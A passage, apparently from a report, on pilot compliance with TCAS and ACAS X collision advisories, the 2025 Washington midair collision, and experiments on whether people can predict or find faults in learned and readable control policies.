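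The lowest figure is partly unfair to pilots. If an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute receives "climb", and its pilot reacts after the standard five seconds and accelerates as expected, it is still descending slightly eight seconds after the advisory. The first edition of the European study used only this strict method. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the pilots' and controllers' federations, quotes that edition's finding that 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski now think the strict method may count too many opposite responses. With the more lenient method, the share was around 5% for climb and descend advisories.

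Compliance is still low. For climb and descend advisories in Europe, it never exceeded 33% under either method, although many more pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly. The American threshold for compliance is 400 feet per minute, about a quarter of the 1,500 these advisories require, so many of the slow responses count as compliance under it.

Pilots are especially reluctant to follow advisories that oppose their current climb or descent. In the American data, they followed only 29% of these advisories overall and 7% on approaches to parallel runways. A pilot on such an approach is about to land, can often see the aircraft on the other runway, and may have to abandon the landing to climb. American rules allow pilots to disregard an advisory if they have definitely identified the other aircraft and can keep clear of it, or if obeying would be dangerous. Some of the non-compliance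 is therefore reasonable, though pilots may sometimes be watching the wrong aircraft.

Pilots report far fewer failures to follow advisories than radar shows. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a leaflet on a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, reports that 15% of advisories were not followed, most often (45% of cases) because the pilot could see the other aircraft. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the same research, instead reports that 15% of pilots who had received an advisory had been involved in an event where one was not followed, and a statistical analysis put the share of advisories not followed at around 11%. The radar figure is probably higher because pilots who climbed too slowly remember having climbed and so don't report a failure.

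The leaflet recommends regular simulator training with realistic scenarios that pilots do not know in advance. Manufacturers have also changed the aircraft. Airbus describes one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow the advisories they receive. Neither function shows the pilot how TCAS reached its decision.

### The pilot in the safety calculation

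Every claim that a collision avoidance system reduces risk depends on an assumption about how pilots respond. TCAS assumes a single response, a five-second delay followed by a standard acceleration. The designers of ACAS X gave the optimiser a range of delays with different probabilities, so that the advice would work reasonably well for both slow and fast pilots. The assumed delay affects when the table gives alerts. In a simplified version with a fixed five-second delay, the table has no alerts in the last five seconds before a potential collision, because no pilot in the model could respond in time. If the model allows immediate responses, the table has alerts closer to the potential collision.

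Whether pilots respond at all matters even more. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters with TCAS under four assumptions about pilot response. The simplest was that pilots follow every advisory. The most detailed used the American radar data to calculate how likely pilots were to follow each climb or descend advisory in the circumstances. Collision risk was higher with the detailed model than with an average response rate, because the average overestimated compliance in the encounters where compliance reduces risk the most.

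For example, suppose that without a pilot response, half of all encounters have a 10% chance of collision and the other half have a 2% chance, and that a response always prevents the collision. The average risk without a response is then 6%. If pilots respond to 66% of advisories in both groups, the overall risk is 0.34 × 6%, or 2.0%. If they respond to 40% in the more dangerous group and 92% in the other, the average response rate is still 66%, but the overall risk is 3.1%.

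Even the detailed model was optimistic, because it assumed that pilots always follow other types of advisory, such as "level off". Pilots in the European data did not always follow them.

By the same arithmetic, the advantage of ACAS X over TCAS shrinks when pilots ignore advisories. Suppose the published risks of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X apply when pilots follow the advice, and that an ignored advisory leaves the risk unchanged. If pilots follow 60% of advisories under both systems, the overall risks are 0.45 with TCAS and 0.43 with ACAS X, so the improvement falls from almost half to about 5%. If pilots followed 70% of ACAS X's advisories because it gave fewer unnecessary alerts, its risk would fall to 0.33. The gain from more credible alerts would be several times the gain from better manoeuvres.

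Nobody yet knows whether it would have that effect. All response rates measured in service come from TCAS, and pilots may treat a system with fewer false alarms differently. They may also follow rarer alerts less well because they have less practice. IATA, the airlines' association, planned to add compliance indicators to its flight-data dashboard in 2025, which would help airlines measure any change.

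### After the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the industry had completed standards for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, in 2018, but nobody had deployed an operational system by January 2026. Boeing and Airbus had been unwilling to fit a system that Europe did not recognize, and recognition took effect only in March 2025.

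American regulators stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers can keep building the existing ones and no rule requires airlines to switch. The NTSB also cites later safety studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. The safety gain is smaller than in the 2012 results and the cut in alerts is larger, but the studies may have used different versions of the system and different encounters.

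The helicopter had no TCAS. The jet did, but it was flying too low to receive a resolution advisory, because TCAS blocks these below 900 feet during a descent. This action constraint exists to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limit, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. ACAS Xa has similar limits, so installing it would not by itself have produced a resolution advisory at that height.

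The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, is still in development and may work down to 100 or 200 feet. AVBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* reports that ACAS Xr would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react, instead of the one second or so they had. In eight seconds, a pilot who took the standard five seconds to respond could have moved the aircraft only 36 feet from its path, while one who responded in three seconds could have moved it up to 100 feet.

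The NTSB (2026) recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration have ACAS X installed in all new aircraft that must now carry TCAS and retrofitted to existing ones. It also recommended that the agency study whether ACAS Xa can give advice at lower altitudes, and require ACAS Xr in helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard is ready. Lowering the altitude limits would protect aircraft that are about to land, but it would also bring back some of the alerts that the current limits prevent, when American pilots have been least willing to obey them.

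Other recommendations would make the warnings more informative. "Traffic, traffic" does not tell pilots where to look, so the NTSB wants the voice alert to give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending. It also wants displays to show which way other aircraft are heading. These changes would give pilots the information they need to find the threat, but would not explain the table.

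Congress has considered some of these changes. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the American pilots' union ALPA, reports that the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, which would require more aircraft to receive the position broadcasts of others. In its analysis of another bill, the ALERT Act, the NTSB notes that the requirement for ACAS Xr would not apply to military aircraft, such as the Army helicopter in the Washington collision.

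## Experiments on whether people can predict a learned policy

Pilots follow or ignore an advisory without seeing the table that produced it. Supporters of readable policies expect that people who can see the rule, or an explanation of it, will predict the policy's actions and notice its faults. Ringer and Tokic write that human-subject studies have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural networks, but the two works they cite are general discussions of interpretable machine learning, and neither tested people on a control policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does mention a user study that favoured trees.

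Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning don't test their explanations on people. In a survey cited by Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, 16 of 74 papers included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write that studies with participants often ask only for opinions, such as how well people feel they understand. They want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation.

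### Predicting the next action

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which a learned policy has to attack one of four areas of each map. They recruited 124 people without AI training and divided them into four groups. One group saw only the game. A second also saw a saliency map, which highlights the inputs that most affect the policy's estimates. A third saw the game with bars showing the rewards and penalties the policy estimated for each action, and the fourth saw the game with both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which area the policy would attack, then saw its actual choice and any explanation their group received.

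Afterwards, participants described how the policy worked. Those who had seen both explanations scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who had seen neither, but they were not consistently better at predicting the policy's choices. Prediction accuracy depended mainly on the situation, and no group improved with practice. At four decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly. When the policy's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

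The policy's estimates wrongly included penalties for attacking friendly forces. The program had incurred these penalties during training, when it sometimes acted at random, but the finished policy no longer made such attacks. The bars displayed the false expectations in many situations, yet only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars mentioned the error. Nobody had asked participants to look for faults, so this result doesn't show how many could have found the error in a deliberate search.

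Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, got better results with explanations of cause and effect. Their policy played StarCraft II, a complex strategy game. An explanation might be that the policy built supply depots instead of barracks because more depots would help it destroy more enemy units. Thirty people received such explanations, 30 saw only video of the game, and two other groups of 30 received different explanations. Everyone then predicted the policy's next action in eight new clips.

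People given the causal explanations predicted 68% of the actions correctly, compared with 53% for those who saw only video. On the study's 16-point scale, which gives one point for "I don't know", the difference was 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.3). This is good evidence that an explanation can improve predictions, but the gain is only a little over one extra correct answer in eight. The researchers also had to draw the diagram of causes by hand, which would be harder for a power grid.

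Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, generate the diagram from recorded games instead. They asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen a few steps later, both with and without the diagram. All eight answered correctly with the diagram and four did without it, even though players without the diagram could look back at earlier moments of the game and see how much each input had contributed to the policy's choice. Four players therefore did better with the diagram and none did worse. If the diagram made no difference, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four differences favoured it, so Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. One player mistook a loop in the diagram for a contradiction until the experimenter explained that it represented a trade-off.

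### Recognising the goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify a policy's goal, which is different from predicting one action. They trained four policies to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people four types of explanation and asked them to identify the policy's goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

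| Explanation | Correct goal | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the policy in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the verbal description almost as well as the video, but it hardly helped them predict the policy. Participants who were "very confident" after reading it were right only 21% of the time. An engineer who asks operators whether an explanation is clear will therefore learn little about whether it helps them predict. The video helped more, which suggests that examples of behaviour may be more useful than reasons for single actions, though even with video people got almost half the answers wrong.

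Only one of these recent experiments used a distilled decision tree, and its participants had an easier task. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave 50 people a tree distilled from a network that plays Ms. Pacman, together with the input values for four situations, and asked which action the tree would select. This tests whether people can follow a tree, but not whether they can predict the policy's behaviour without knowing the inputs, as a driver who cannot see the queues on the other roads would have to.

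The inputs had no plain meaning either. They were numbers a network had calculated from the screen image, such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". The printed questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree tests feature 13 first, so readers cannot check the answers. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tree was easier to predict than the network. Qian and colleagues also made trees for a simulated lunar lander, whose inputs are speeds and angles that an engineer would recognise, but they did not test people on those trees.

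### Finding faults in readable rules

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on a task similar to an engineer's inspection of a policy. They wrote rules for robots playing capture the flag on a small grid, using signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always stay out of this area" or "reach the flag within ten steps". Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a loss or ruled out every plan. The opposing robots never moved.

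The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, got 45% of the answers right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three answers. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were sound (Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.82), but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer who approved a policy after one successful run would be making the same mistake.

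Presenting the rules in plain English or as a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better than others, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. *STL*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), found no clear benefit from practice. Accuracy averaged 65% and did not differ significantly among people who received active training, active training with feedback, or neither.

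### A clear model and a large mistake

The largest experiments on readable models were about pricing, not control. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Most of the experiments also varied whether the formula used two features or eight. Everyone saw essentially the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the formula.

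In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting its output, by about 0.9 standard deviations. The visible eight-feature formula was harder to simulate than any other, including the hidden ones.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The effect was small in the first experiment, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the second and fourth. It did not appear in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the formula. In the fourth experiment, the difference was no longer significant when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from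 the apartment.

These results suggest two easy precautions for inspecting a decision tree. Before opening the tree, an engineer could write down the command they expect in each of a dozen situations, then compare their answers with the tree's commands. A program could also mark unusual leaves, such as one that covers both comfortable and overheated rooms.

The analogy with engineers is weak in other ways. The participants were laypeople paid between $1 and $2.50, and they judged apartments one at a time. A responsible engineer has a written limit, more time and a professional reason to look for trouble. More importantly, the engineer can search for situations in which the rule goes wrong. The researchers did this when they chose the apartment with three bathrooms, since the coefficients showed that the formula overvalued bathrooms. Being able to read the formula therefore helped people who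 were looking for a fault, although it hindered those who were only using its output.

### Does better prediction lead to acceptance?

Two of these experiments changed how well people could predict a system without changing how reliable it was. In the study by Madumal and colleagues, all four groups watched the same policy. The causal explanations improved predictions but did not significantly change ratings of how predictable, reliable or safe the policy was. With 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in trust.

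The apartment experiments were large enough to give clearer results. People who could simulate the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of a hidden eight-feature formula. In the first experiment, any difference was probably no larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better by accepting the prediction.

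Neither experiment made the system more regular, as a fixed cycle does for a traffic signal. Researchers could test the effect of regularity by giving households two heating controllers that keep rooms equally warm, use the same energy and fail equally often. One would start heating at the same times every day and the other at varying times. If people overrode the irregular controller more often, the difference would be due to predictability. A second comparison could keep the timing regular and vary how often the heating fails.

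Being able to intervene may matter more than being able to predict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Engineers could give occupants a similar choice and still verify the policy. If a policy issues setpoints between 20 and 23 degrees and occupants may shift them by up to one degree, the engineer can check every setpoint from 19 to 24 in advance. It is uncertain whether one degree would satisfy occupants because, unlike people adjusting forecasts in an experiment, they have to live with the resulting temperature.

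### From one session to months of use

Participants in the Ms. Pacman study took a median of 14 minutes, those in the StarCraft study about 40 minutes, and those in the study by Anderson and colleagues up to two hours. A heating controller that acts every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 decisions a year. Its users see the same kind of winter morning dozens of times and may learn what to expect without any explanation. The lack of improvement over 14 decisions is only weak evidence against this, because those decisions covered many different situations.

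Experiments can also overestimate how well people would predict at home. The researchers asked for predictions and paid participants to think about them, while an occupant may ignore the thermostat until the room is uncomfortable. Opinions also change over months, as one Nest user's did, and a session of an hour or two is too short to show that.

A laboratory session has more in common with an engineer's review than with daily use, because the engineer also examines an unfamiliar policy for a limited time and answers a definite question. The results on finding faults are therefore more relevant to approval than the results on prediction are to daily life. Siu and colleagues still warn against applying their figures directly to real validation, because practitioners may have more relevant training and some idea of how often such systems are faulty, and they have more to lose from a mistake.

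### A test with planted violations

None of these experiments tested whether licensed engineers can find planted violations of an operational constraint in a learned policy. The capture-the-flag study comes closest, but its experts were people familiar with formal methods, and they checked rules for plans instead of a controller.

In a direct test, researchers would recruit people who approve signal timings or building controls and give them policies from their own field, each with a written list of limits. Some policies would contain a planted fault, such as a leaf that keeps the cooling off in some overheated rooms. The researchers would use a solver beforehand to confirm that each planted fault breaks a limit and that the other policies break none.

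To find out whether readability helps, the researchers should give every group the same policies, as in the apartment experiments. One group would read the decision trees. A second group could only enter situations and see the resulting commands, as if the policy were a neural network. A third could use a program that checks every leaf of a tree.

Engineers who say a limit fails should have to name a situation in which it does, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as finding a fault. They should also be able to answer that the policy alone doesn't determine whether the limit holds, which is correct for a constraint on outcomes, such as a minimum room temperature.

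Researchers should report missed faults and false alarms separately. If half the policies are faulty, an engineer who approves 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones is right 65% of the time but misses most of the faulty ones.

Such a test needs many engineers or a lot of their time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 70% in the share of faults found, each group needs about 93 engineers if each reviews one faulty policy. If each reviews ten, about 26 per group may be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results. If each also reviews ten sound policies, at half an hour per review, each engineer would work for ten hours. Real faults are probably rarer than one policy in two, and reviewers who seldom see a fault may search less carefully. But if only one policy in ten were faulty, each engineer would need 100 reviews to see ten faults.

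The group with the checking program should find every violation of the written action constraints, so the test also needs faults that violate none of them. For example, a policy might keep a side road at red indefinitely, and the program would pass it if the constraints included no maximum wait. The number of engineers who object to such a policy would show how much human inspection adds to an automatic check.
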